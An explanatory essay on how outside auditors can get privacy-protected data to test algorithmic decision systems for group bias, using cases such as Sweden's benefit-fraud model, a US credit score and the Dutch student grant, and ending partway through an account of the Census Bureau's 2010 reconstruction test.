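# Privacy-preserving data access for outside auditors of AI systems, judged by the experience of statistical agencies

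## What an outside audit measures and why it needs personal data

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a job interview, a loan or a visit from a fraud investigator. An algorithm audit is a systematic test of such a system, often to find out whether it treats some groups of people differently from others. For that, auditors need to know what the system decided about each person and which group the person belongs to. The group often depends on a sensitive attribute, such as race, origin, religion, health or disability, and data on it can expose the people the audit should protect. Census bureaus and other statistical agencies have worked on the same problem for decades, because they publish facts about groups while trying to keep individuals hidden. Their experience is evidence of how each method of protection would affect an audit.

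### A benefit model in Sweden

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, pays parents who stay home from work with a sick child. It used a machine-learning model to give applicants risk scores and investigated those with high scores. From October 2021, journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked the agency about its models under freedom-of-information law. The agency refused to answer for three years, arguing that this would help fraudsters. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, it withheld even figures it had already published in its annual reports.

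The agency had denied the journalists the dataset, but they got it from the ISF, the authority that supervises the agency. The ISF had used the dataset for a 2018 report, in which it examined the model and concluded that the model did not ensure equal treatment.

The dataset covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, with the result of each investigation. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The data came as five files, each split by a single characteristic: gender, birth abroad, foreign background, income or education. A person's row in one file could not be linked to their row in another. Lighthouse could therefore show that the model picked women more than 1.5 times as often as men, and people with a foreign background close to 2.5 times as often as people with a Swedish one, but it could not test how the model treated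 women with a foreign background, who may well have fared worst.

IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the welfare agency stopped using the model that summer. The agency told Computer Weekly that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI regulation (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*). Because the model was no longer in use, IMY saw no reason to investigate further and closed the case without ruling on whether the model was lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

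### Who counts as an outside auditor

The ISF and Lighthouse each carried out an outside audit, which is a test of an AI system by someone who neither built it nor works for the organisation that uses it. The audited organisation is the company or public body whose system is tested. Terms vary in the literature. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an auditor internal if she belongs to the organisation, external if the organisation hires her, and third-party if neither is true. Regulators, journalists and non-profits can all be third-party auditors. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) likewise defines third-party audits as those done without a contract with the developer. But some people also use "third party" for a consultant whom the company pays, as *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points out.

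Internal auditors usually have the easiest access to records, but they don't have to publish what they find. In February 2024 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested a model that vets benefit payments and found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed. Computer Weekly reports that the public learned of this because a campaign group made a freedom-of-information request. Other bodies hardly look for such disparities. Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen (2026), examined seven authorities, including Försäkringskassan, and found that their main weakness was in preventive work, especially in mapping the risks of ethnic discrimination. The Swedish government, Regeringen, replied that the authorities are held back partly because they are unsure which methods they may use.

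A contracted auditor works with the data the client supplies. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly "bias audit" and publish a summary. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examines 116 of these audits. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and a few used applicant scores from a random-number generator. One auditor gave tools a verdict of "passed" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. New York's State Comptroller has since called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An outside auditor has no client to please, but she also has no contract that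 entitles her to data, so her work depends heavily on the terms on which she gets access.

### The group gap

In a hypothetical audit, a model decides on 10,000 applicants, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. It selects 4,000 people from group A, a selection rate of 50%, and 800 from group B, a rate of 40%. The group gap is the difference between groups in a rate that the auditor measures, here 50 − 40 = 10 percentage points. Group B also contains a subgroup of 40 people, of whom the model selects 10, or 25%.

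American employment regulators often look at the ratio of the rates instead. Under their four-fifths rule of thumb, a group's rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick and colleagues explain the rule with the same rates, 50% and 40%, which give a ratio of exactly 0.8, just within the rule. If the model had selected 799 people from group B instead of 800, the ratio would have been below 0.8.

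The size of each group matters as much as the gap between their rates. Changing one decision moves group A's rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point, but it moves the subgroup's rate by 2.5 points. If the auditor treats these applicants as a sample of everyone the model might judge, a standard 95% interval for the gap between A and B runs from about 7.6 to 12.4 points. The interval for the subgroup's rate runs from about 14% to 40%, so its upper end just reaches the rate for group B as a whole. The auditor is least certain about the rate for the 40 people who seem to fare worst, and they are also the easiest to identify.

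### Right and wrong decisions

Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were right. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) lists this as the measure's main drawback, since equal or unequal selection rates can mask differences in error. To find errors, the auditor needs the true outcome for each person, which in the invented audit is whether the applicant was qualified. She can then sort everyone into a confusion matrix, a four-cell table of right and wrong decisions. The table below does this once for group A and twice for group B, under two assumptions about how many people in group B were qualified.

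| | Group A | Group B, if 800 were qualified | Group B, if 1,000 were qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 3,200 | 640 | 640 |
| Qualified, rejected | 800 | 160 | 360 |
| Unqualified, selected | 800 | 160 | 160 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 3,200 | 1,040 | 840 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 13.3% | 16% |
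| Precision | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the model rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. Precision is the share of selected people who were qualified. The gap in selection is 10 points under both assumptions, but the model rejects qualified people equally often in both groups under one and nearly twice as often in group B under the other. An auditor who has only the decisions cannot tell which assumption is correct.

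A model's scores are calibrated if, in each group, about 70% of people who score 0.7 turn out to be qualified, and the corresponding share does at every other score. Calibration is easily confused with equal precision, which applies to yes-or-no decisions, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains. A model can satisfy one without the other. All these measures require group membership. The selection rate also requires the model's decisions, both error rates and precision require decisions and true outcomes, and calibration requires scores and true outcomes.

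These measures can conflict for purely arithmetical reasons. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then it follows from the definitions that

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate).

Suppose two groups differ in p, as A and B do under the first assumption (50% and 40%). If the model makes some mistakes and has the same precision and false negative rate in both groups, the false positive rates have to differ.

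The Swedish data show such a conflict. The model flagged people as suspicious, so a false positive meant an investigation of someone who had made no mistake. Lighthouse Reports found that this happened to people with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as to people with a Swedish one. Yet the model's flags were 1.2 times as precise for people with a foreign background, so on precision alone they look like the better-treated group. The agency's own fairness procedure first checked whether a group's share among the flagged had doubled, halved or moved by more than 30 points, and applied a version of the precision test only to groups where it had. When Lighthouse ran the data through this procedure, only education failed the first step, and every group passed the second.

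True outcomes are hard to obtain because an organisation rarely learns how the people it turned away would have done. In Sweden, the 1,047 random investigations provided outcomes for a random sample. Men made up 43.94% of that sample, so Lighthouse estimated that about 429,614 of the 977,730 applicants in 2017 were men. It multiplied such totals by the rate of mistakes in the random sample, then subtracted the mistakes the model had caught to estimate how many it had missed. The false negative rates therefore depend heavily on a sample of about a thousand people. The outcome measure was also crude, because a "mistake" could be fraud or an honest error and the data did not distinguish them.

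### Tables, records and queries

An auditor may receive tables of counts, individual records with the model's decisions, or permission to query the model, and sometimes a combination.

With tables, the auditor can compute gaps only between the groups that the table-maker chose to separate, though even these can be useful evidence. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) recounts that in 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only confusion matrices for the tax administration's childcare-benefit fraud model, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government. But the auditor can't use a table of groups A and B to examine the subgroup of 40 people or to look for causes.

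Individual records let the auditor define the groups herself. She can find the subgroup, compare applicants with similar experience, see where values are missing and work out how uncertain each figure is. ProPublica, an American newsroom, had such records in 2016 when it tested COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The five Swedish files also had a row per person, but each held only one characteristic, so an auditor could learn little more from them than from five tables.

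An auditor who can query the model can run experiments. She submits an applicant's details, changes one, resubmits them and compares the answers. As Cen and Alur note, she can do this before anyone uses the system on real people. She also depends less on the organisation's honesty. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) relies only on the queries and answers that auditors collect themselves. The auditor needs nothing else from the model to calculate selection rates, but for error rates she also needs true outcomes, which the model's answers don't contain. To measure the gap between groups among actual applicants, she must submit the details of realistic applicants whose group she knows, which usually requires personal data.

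An auditor needs fewer queries if she sees more of each answer. In tests on census survey data, *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) found that an auditor who saw the model's raw scores needed roughly a third of the queries of one who saw only decisions. Access to the model's inner layers adds less. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between groups, then trained a second network to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. When the second network was reasonably large, more queries cut its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the classifiers' inner layers cut it by only 1 to 3. The classifiers were toy models with five inputs, and each group supplied the same number of queries, so these figures will not carry over to a real hiring system. More queries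 will probably still help more than inner access, because a group gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor mostly lacks cases from which to estimate them.

An auditor who has only the model file or only the outcomes cannot answer every question. In earlier Dutch and French investigations, Lighthouse Reports obtained working code and models but never learned whether the people flagged had done anything wrong. In Sweden it had the outcomes but no model, so it could measure the disparities but not explain them.

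### Exposure to the auditor and to the public

An audit that uses personal data can expose people in two ways. During the work, the auditor may recognise someone in the records or lose the file. Once the results are published, any reader may work out something about a person from the figures. If the model had rejected all 40 members of the subgroup, a published approval rate of 0% would reveal each member's rejection to any reader who knew they had applied.

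Giving an auditor access to data and publishing her findings call for different safeguards. An organisation can vet an auditor, bind her to secrecy and watch how she works, but it cannot do this with the public. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, addresses privacy at publication and does not restrict the auditor's access on privacy grounds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns safety audits of leading AI companies, proposes a similar division for sensitive information in general, with a full report for boards, executives and some regulators and a redacted one for everyone else.

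In the Swedish case, Lighthouse published its dataset online, so anyone could see whatever the ISF let the journalists see. Providing files that nobody could join was a sensible precaution for data that would be published, but it would have needlessly limited what an auditor working under supervision could learn.

### Statistical agencies and audited organisations

A statistical agency, such as a national census bureau, collects records from people and businesses, promises to keep them confidential and publishes statistics from them. Many agencies also let approved researchers work with more detailed data under supervision. An organisation that holds the data for an audit is in a similar position. Both hold records about identifiable people, deal with outsiders who have a legitimate interest in groups, and must decide how much detail to give up to protect privacy. The outsiders often cannot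 check how the lost detail affected their results, because they would need the records they are not allowed to see.

Statistical agencies and audited organisations have different interests, though. An agency wants users to believe its figures, and it normally loses nothing if they show that one group fares worse than another. An audited organisation may face lawsuits or bad press over the same finding, and can gain from a result that obscures it. Zaccour and colleagues warn that organisations may take credit for openness while handing over poor data that leaves disparities hidden. In their simulated audits, some common privacy protections hid real disparities, so this can happen even without bad intent.

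An agency's choice of a method does not prove that the method is safe in an audited organisation's hands. Either might merge the 40 people into group B on the ground that members of such a small group are easy to identify. The audit would still show the 10-point gap but no longer show the 25% selection rate. An agency would lose some detail this way, but the audited organisation would benefit, because the missing rate is its most embarrassing number.

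## How auditors obtain attributes that the audited organisation does not hold

Many organisations do not record race, origin or health, and the law often restricts them from doing so. An auditor may therefore be unable to calculate the gap between groups even with every record an organisation has. She has three ways to find out who belongs to which group. She can ask the people concerned. She can use a proxy, which is a guess at a person's sensitive attribute from something else, such as a surname or postcode. Or she can arrange record linkage, in which a body that already holds the attribute, often a statistical agency, matches its records to the organisation's.

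### Asking people

An auditor who asks people for the attribute learns it as they understand it, but only for those who reply. Suppose she writes to all 10,000 applicants in the invented audit after the model has decided. In group A, selected and rejected applicants reply equally often, so the selection rate among those who reply is still 50%. In group B, three quarters of the 800 selected applicants reply, but only half of the 1,200 rejected ones do. She hears from 600 selected and 600 rejected people in group B, so its selection rate appears to be 50% instead of 40%, and her data no longer show the gap between the groups.

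An organisation can avoid this by asking for the attribute on the application form, before anyone knows the outcome. Applicants may still leave the question blank for fear that the answer will count against them. An auditor who arrives years later, as the journalists did in Sweden, can no longer ask at that stage.

### Guessing from surname and address

The crudest proxies use a single fact, such as the racial make-up of a person's postcode. Surname-and-address methods combine two. Marc Elliott and colleagues published a well-known version in 2009, built on the US Census Bureau's list of surnames. The auditor starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then uses Bayes' rule to update that share according to where the person lives. With two groups, the formula is

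P(B | surname, postcode) = P(B | surname) × P(postcode | B) / [P(B | surname) × P(postcode | B) + P(A | surname) × P(postcode | A)].

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 70% to group A, and that 5 in 1,000 members of group B live in her postcode, compared with 1 in 1,000 members of group A. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.0015 for B and 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007 for A. The probability that she belongs to group B is therefore 0.0015/(0.0015 + 0.0007), or about 68%, up from 30% based on her surname alone.

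The formula treats surname and address as unrelated within each group. That is wrong if, for instance, members of group B with typical group A surnames mostly live in group A areas.

The auditor can turn these probabilities into labels by counting everyone above 50% as B, but she will then be wrong about nearly a third of applicants like this one. She can instead use them as weights, counting this applicant as 0.68 of a person in B and 0.32 of a person in A. Weighting gives the right gap in selection rates if members of A and B with the same surname and postcode have the same chance of selection. If B fares worse than A even among such people, weighting mixes some of each group's results into the other's, and the gap comes out too small.

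### What wrong labels do to the gap

Suppose the auditor labels 2,000 applicants as B and 8,000 as A. The totals are right, but 20% of those labelled B are really A, and 5% of those labelled A are really B. Each kind of error affects 400 people. The measured rate for B is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 42%, and for A it is 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 40% = 49.5%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. In general, if a and b are the shares of wrong labels in the two groups,

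measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b).

The ratio of the two rates rises from 0.80 to 0.85, which could change a verdict under the four-fifths rule. If the true rate in group B were 38%, the true ratio would be 0.76, below the 0.80 threshold, but with these errors the auditor would measure 0.82.

This assumes that the errors are unrelated to the decision within each true group. In the example, this means the model selects 50% of the 400 mislabelled people from A and 40% of the 400 from B, the same rates as in each group overall. If so, an auditor who knows how often her labels are wrong, perhaps because she has the true attribute for a random sample, can divide the measured gap of 7.5 points by 0.75 to recover the true gap of 10 points.

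The assumption often fails in practice, because the facts that cause the auditor's errors may also affect the model's output. The 400 people from A may be mislabelled because they live in a mostly B area. If the model scores everyone from that area lower, the measured gap can be larger than the true one. If the 400 are well-paid newcomers whom the model scores highly, the measured gap can almost vanish. The table shows both cases, with the true rates fixed at 50% and 40%.

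| | Measured rate, A | Measured rate, B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong labels | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Errors unrelated to the decision | 49.5% | 42% | 7.5 points |
| Model selects 30% of the 400 people from A labelled B | 50.5% | 38% | 12.5 points |
| Model selects 75% of the 400 people from A labelled B | 48.25% | 47% | 1.25 points |

Proxies are least useful for the subgroup of 40. A proxy might correctly identify 32 of them and wrongly add only 1% of the other 9,960 applicants, or about 100 people. Three quarters of the people it labels would then not belong to the subgroup. Even if the errors are unrelated to the decision, the measured selection rate would be about 42% instead of 25%, and the subgroup would seem to do slightly better than group B as a whole.

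### A credit score tested with linked records

Two teams tested the same American credit score, VantageScore 4.0, with different data on race and reached opposite conclusions. The score runs from 300 to 850 and predicts from a person's credit file whether they will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next two years. It cannot use race, income, address or age.

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. The linked data covered everyone with a Social Security number born from 1978 to 1985, and a 1% sample of people of all ages. The credit records were snapshots taken every four years from 2004 to 2020. The researchers took race from people's own answers to the census or a large Census Bureau survey.

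The study's *Online Appendix* describes the matching. The credit bureau replaced each Social Security number with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same number, and sent the data to the Census Bureau. The two bodies had agreed on the scrambling method and kept it from the researchers. The Census Bureau then replaced each hash with its own anonymous key, which it also attaches to census forms and tax returns. (Cryptographic joins can go further and match two lists without either side revealing its list.) The researchers could not publish or reverse-engineer the scoring formula, and the Census Bureau checked their results for disclosure of confidential information.

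Linkage also misses people. The Census Bureau can attach a linkage key to about 90–93% of census records, and by one estimate the rate is 92% for White people, 88% for Black people and 80% for Hispanic people. The census also misses some people entirely. When a link fails, the person is left out of the data rather than put in the wrong group, as happens when an attribute is guessed wrongly. Missing people change the measured gap between groups only if they fare differently from the rest of their group, as recent immigrants, for example, may well do.

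In 2020 the average credit score was 719 for White, 621 for Black, 670 for Hispanic and 746 for Asian people. These differences don't show bias by themselves, because a score that predicts late payment should differ between groups that pay late at different rates. Bakker and colleagues therefore tested calibration by checking which people fell at least 90 days behind in the four years after their 2016 score. Among people who scored 650, 61% of Black people, 52% of Hispanic people, 51% of Native Americans, 47% of White people and 39% of Asian people did.

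Black borrowers fell behind more often than White borrowers with the same score. These percentages would be equal if the score were calibrated, so the score understates the difference between the groups. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if the score included the predictive information in race, the gap between Black and White averages would grow from about 100 points to about 130. They found a similar pattern by class. At a score of 650, 54% of people from the poorest fifth of families fell behind, compared with 43% from the richest fifth.

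The test covers the general population, which differs from the people a lender deals with. A 2024 study by Blattner and Nelson found no such bias among mortgage applicants. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible if lenders use other information to make up for the score's errors.

### Why the company found no bias

VantageScore Solutions, the company behind the score, had run its own calibration test on data from 2014 to 2016. It matched credit records to the racial make-up of each ZIP code and concluded that the score was not biased against any racial or ethnic group. The two tests used different years and different people, and either difference could have explained the disagreement. Bakker and colleagues therefore repeated the company's test on their own records, using the racial make-up of each ZIP code instead of self-reported race or ethnicity. This time they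 also found no bias, and they conclude that the ZIP-code proxy is the main reason the original results differed.

This can happen because of how the weighting works. In a ZIP code where half the residents are Black and half are White, every borrower counts as half Black and half White, so the area contributes the same rate of late payment to both groups, however much the real rates differ. Only differences between ZIP codes can affect the result. Among people with the same score, most of the racial difference in late payment apparently lies within ZIP codes.

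ZIP codes worked well as a proxy for race in estimating median scores. In areas where more than 60% of residents are Black, the median score was 602, close to the true median of 604 for Black people. For White people the figures were 737 and 743. But an auditor who trusted the proxy because of these medians would have missed a 14-point difference between Black and White borrowers at a score of 650, so she needs to check a proxy on the measure she plans to report.

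### A second definition of bias

The researchers tested calibration by comparing people with the same score. They also compared people with the same outcome, which tests what statisticians call balance. Among people who did not fall 90 days behind between 2016 and 2020, Black people's average score in 2016 was 75 points lower than White people's, Hispanic people's was 36 points lower, and Asian people's was 17 points higher. Among those who did fall behind, the gap between Black and White people was 39 points.

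By this definition the score is biased against Black borrowers, because those who pay on time get lower scores than White borrowers who also pay on time. By the first definition it errs in Black borrowers' favour. Both findings are correct. An imperfect score misses some people who will pay, and in a group where more people fall behind, more of the reliable payers probably have files that look like those of people who fall behind. As with the error rates in the Swedish benefit model, a score generally cannot satisfy both definitions while the groups' underlying repayment rates differ.

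The choice of definition therefore matters as much as the data. The 2025 abstract of *Credit Access in the United States* presents both results. The main text of the May 2026 version focuses on calibration and leaves the details of balance to the appendix, so someone who reads only the main text could easily miss the balance result.

### The Dutch student grant

The American researchers worked with individual records. In the Netherlands, auditors measured a group gap without ever seeing any individual's origin.

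DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents, some €200 a month more according to DutchNews.nl (2024). From 2012 to 2023 it used a formula to decide whose address to check. It was much simpler than a machine-learning model, but an auditor needs the same data to test either. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, print it in full:

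risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment).

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points for distance and age ranged from 120 for a student aged 15 to 18 in the same postcode as their parents to 5 for a student over 25 who lived more than 50 km away from them. The adjustment added at most 30 points, depending on discrepancies in registered ages and on how long the student had lived away from home.

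A 19-year-old at the lowest vocational level who lived 500 metres from their parents scored 1.2 × 95 = 114. A university student of the same age who lived 100 km away scored 0.8 × 20 = 16. DUO counted a score of 60 or more as high risk. Its staff then went down the list and chose by hand whom to check.

According to the first report on the case by Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that tests algorithms, journalists reported in 2023 that lawyers had defended 376 students whom DUO accused of misusing the grant, 367 of whom had a migration background. The education minister stopped use of the formula and hired the accountancy firm PwC to investigate, while DUO hired Algorithm Audit. But DUO held no data on the students' origin. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* gives EU data protection law as the reason.

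PwC used migration statistics by postcode as a proxy for students' backgrounds, but could not establish with certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases alike. Its wider investigation nevertheless concluded that the system had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, meaning that apparently neutral criteria had put them at a disadvantage.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses the linked figures, which came two months later. DUO sent Statistics Netherlands, the national statistical agency, the citizen numbers of more than 300,000 students, along with each student's education, age, distance from their parents, risk category and the result of any check or appeal. The agency matched these records to countries of birth and returned only totals for 1,401 groups of students. It rounded every total to the nearest ten and published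 nothing about groups smaller than ten.

A student has a non-European background in these figures if they or a parent were born outside Europe. The table follows the students who received the grant in February 2014.

| Stage | Students | With a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High risk according to the formula | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Chosen by staff for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
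| Checked, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Checked, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Compared with students of Dutch origin, those with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk rating, 6.2 times as likely to face a check, and 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found nothing wrong. The formula had this effect because it used education level and distance from the parents' home. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of students at the lowest vocational level, against 13.2% at university, and they more often lived near their parents. Age narrowed the gap, since the formula gave younger students more points and students with a non-European background were older on average.

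Most of the disparity arose after the formula had rated the students, so an audit of the formula alone would have missed it. Among students rated high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to choose one with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It mentions instructions such as one that exempted student houses from visits, but did not investigate the cause.

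The figures don't show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. DUO checked them far more, so it was bound to find more misuse among them. The random sample was too small to answer the question.

The 2019 results depend heavily on whether the comparison includes students whose parents' address was unknown. The formula gave these students no rating, and about 70% of them had a non-European background. With them included, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as other students to get a high-risk rating. Without them, the published totals imply that the formula rated about 48% of students with a non-European background as high risk, and about 34% of everyone else.

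Group totals also limited what the auditors could do. They had not asked for risk categories broken down by type of education, so they could not test the formula on vocational students alone, the main group still entitled to the grant in 2019. Rounding also matters in small groups, though it hardly affects a total of 248,650. Of the students with no risk rating, staff chose about 40 for a check in 2019, and about 30 of those had a non-European background. The true counts could be 35 to 44 and 25 to 34, so the true share could be between 57% and 97%. In the invented audit, the same rounding would leave the subgroup's selection rate between 11% and 40%.

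The government apologised on 1 March 2024, when it published PwC's findings but did not yet have the linked figures. Those figures arrived in May and showed that students with a non-European background had faced more checks even when they were rated low-risk, as Erasmus Magazine reported in *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). According to DataGuidance, the Dutch privacy regulator found that DUO had no valid legal basis for the processing because its risk factors had no objective justification. In October a court ruled that evidence from such discriminatory checks was invalid, and in November the minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, as Algorithm Audit records.

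### Searching for harmed groups without the attribute

Statistics Netherlands needed to know each student's origin to produce its totals. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work at Algorithm Audit, later tested whether an auditor could have detected the problem without such data. They used clustering, which sorts people by their characteristics without predefined groups.

Their program begins with all students in one cluster. At each step it takes the cluster in which high-risk ratings vary most and splits it in two by the students' education, age and distance from their parents. It keeps the split if at least one new cluster has an average rating no lower than the original's and neither is too small. A program that searches for differences tends to find some by chance, so the team set aside 20% of the students and tested the differences on them.

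The program produced three clusters from the 2014 data, without the 34,050 students who had no rating. The formula rated 3% of the first cluster as high risk, 19% of the second and 50% of the third. Students in the third cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. Holstege and colleagues then estimated that 10% of students in the first cluster, 17% in the second and 41% in the third had a non-European background. They see this as evidence that the method can point human experts to groups that deserve a closer look.

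The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the program sorted students by the same three characteristics that the formula used. It therefore largely reproduced the formula, which the auditors could have read. They could not have learned from the formula who those students were, and the estimates of 10%, 17% and 41% came from Statistics Netherlands' totals. Clustering may be more informative for a model with hundreds of inputs, where nobody can see from the code which people get high scores, but someone would still have to find out who is in the clusters.

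Clusters cannot stand in for the attribute either. If an auditor assigned everyone in a cluster that cluster's average rate, she would calculate that the formula rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk and 18% of everyone else, a gap of 10 points. The linked totals for the same students give about 37% and 16%, a gap of 21 points. The calculation misses the disparity within clusters, which is more than half of the total, because it treats everyone in a cluster alike, as the credit-score company's test did with everyone in a ZIP code.

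The method also needs large groups. For the 2014 data, the team considered minimum cluster sizes from 5,000 to 30,000 students. Much lower minimums are possible with less data, but differences between smaller clusters are more likely to be due to chance. A subgroup of 40 among 10,000 applicants would almost certainly be hidden in a larger cluster.

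## What counts as exposing a person, and the dispute over the 2010 census

In the Dutch student-grant audit, Statistics Netherlands rounded its totals and left out the smallest groups. Whether an audit needs such precautions depends on what counts as exposing a person and how much an outsider can work out from tables of counts. The US Census Bureau tested how much an outsider could work out from its 2010 census tables, and experts still disagree about what the test proved.

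### Identity, attributes and groups

Disclosure means learning something about an identifiable person from data or statistics meant to protect them. In identity disclosure, someone works out which record belongs to a named person. In attribute disclosure, someone learns a fact about a named person, such as her religion or a model's decision about her. The two usually go together, because whoever finds a person's record can read the rest of it. But attribute disclosure can also happen alone. If a subgroup's selection rate were 0%, a reader would know every member's outcome without knowing which record belonged to whom.

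Readers can also learn something about a group and apply it to its members. In the invented audit, the model selected 40% of group B, so a guess that it rejected a particular member has a 60% chance of being right. Most definitions do not count this as disclosure, because the guess hardly depends on that member's own record. Without that record, the audit would show that the model selected 799 or 800 of the other 1,999 members, which is still about 40%.

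*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes leave-one-out reasoning, under which an agency should prevent only the inferences that outsiders could not have made without the person's own answers. Its example is Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of the 20,463 residents described themselves as White in 2020. Anyone can guess that a given resident is White and almost certainly be right, but the guess would be just as good if she had never filled in the form, so the agency need not prevent it.

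The objection to leave-one-out reasoning is that a good guess can hurt a person whether or not it relied on her record. If the model rejects all 40 members of the subgroup, a table that leaves out any one of them shows 39 rejections out of 39. Readers will still be almost sure that the fortieth was rejected, even though her record added very little. However, an auditor could block such guesses only by hiding the group's rejection rate, which is what the audit is meant to measure. The objection is a reason to consider who might misuse a finding, but it can't be a general rule for audits.

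### How harmless tables combine

Suppose the audited organisation reports that its model selected 800 of 2,000 applicants in group B. A later table leaves out one applicant, perhaps because she withdrew her consent, and shows 799 of 1,999. Anyone who knows who is missing can subtract one table from the other and learn that the model selected her. If the later table had shown 800 of 1,999, they would know that the model rejected her. Both tables describe about 2,000 people, so a rule against publishing small groups would not have blocked either table.

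People inside a group can subtract themselves. If a county has two breweries and the Census Bureau publishes their total number of employees, each owner can work out the other's number. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a protest against a US order that bans adding noise to census figures, repeats this example and adds one in which nobody needs inside knowledge. Two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each have one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid singling out a firm, the Bureau publishes only totals for pairs of firms. With invented numbers, they might be:

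- both firms in North Bend: 40 employees
- both firms in South Bend: 25
- both breweries: 50
- the two publicly owned firms, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler: 35

The last two totals add up to 85, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting South Bend's 25 leaves 60, so the North Bend brewery has 30 employees. The other three firms then have 10, 20 and 5.

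### Reconstruction on a tiny table

Reconstruction means working back from published tables to the individual records behind them. Suppose six people applied to a small office, and the organisation publishes three tables about them.

| Table | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group and sex | 2 women, 1 man | 1 woman, 2 men |
| Group and decision | 2 selected, 1 rejected | 1 selected, 2 rejected |

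| Table | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and decision | 1 selected, 2 rejected | 2 selected, 1 rejected |

None of these tables reveals anyone's outcome by itself. Let x be the number of selected women in group B. The model selected one woman in all, so it selected 1 − x women from group A. It selected two people from group A, so it selected 2 − (1 − x) = 1 + x men there. Group A has only one man, so x must be 0.

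The model therefore rejected the woman in group B and selected the man in group A. Subtraction shows that it also selected one of the two women in group A and one of the two men in group B, and rejected the others. This completes the list of six records. Anyone who knows the woman in group B can now tell that the model rejected her. The two women in group A are better protected, because a reader knows that the model selected one of them but not which.

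A computer does the same with larger tables. It treats the number of people with each combination of characteristics as an unknown, turns every published figure into an equation, and looks for whole numbers that satisfy all the equations. Several lists of records often fit, so an attacker can generate many of them and put the most trust in the records that appear in every list, as the privacy blog *Ted is writing things* explains.

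### The Census Bureau's attack on its own tables

The 2010 census counted 308,745,538 people in 6,207,027 inhabited blocks, the smallest areas on the census map. To protect people's privacy, the Bureau swapped some households with households in other places before making its tables. It then published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single blocks. It was much stricter with individual records, giving outside researchers only a 10% sample that identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

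Abowd's team, most of them employees or contractors of the Bureau, tested whether the tables revealed those records. They took about 5 billion statistics from 34 sets of tables, treated them as equations, and solved for each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). This was trivial for one block in Yankton, South Dakota, which had a single resident. Three tables together describe him as a White, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For an Alabama block of 16 people, the team used software to establish that only one list of records fits the tables.

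The same was true of 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, when age was sorted into 38 groups. An attacker can tell which blocks these are without any confidential data. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the Bureau's swapped file. With age in groups, 91.9% of the records matched people's original answers, but only 46.6% did with exact age.

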